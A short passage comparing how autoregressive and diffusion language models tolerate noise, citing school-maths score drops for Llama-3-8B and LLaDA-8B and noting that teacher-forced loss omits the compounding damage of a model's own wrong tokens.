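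Researchers attribute diffusion models' tolerance of noise mainly to delayed decisions. An autoregressive model fixes each token as soon as it writes it, so a wrong token affects everything that follows, while a diffusion model can wait to fill uncertain positions until it has more context. At the same noise level, Llama-3-8B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.8% to 51.2%, while that of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, fell from 70.2% to 62.8%. An autoregressive model's loss on a fixed text measures how well it predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. A predicted change in that loss therefore leaves out the damage that the model's own wrong tokens do to the rest of its answer.
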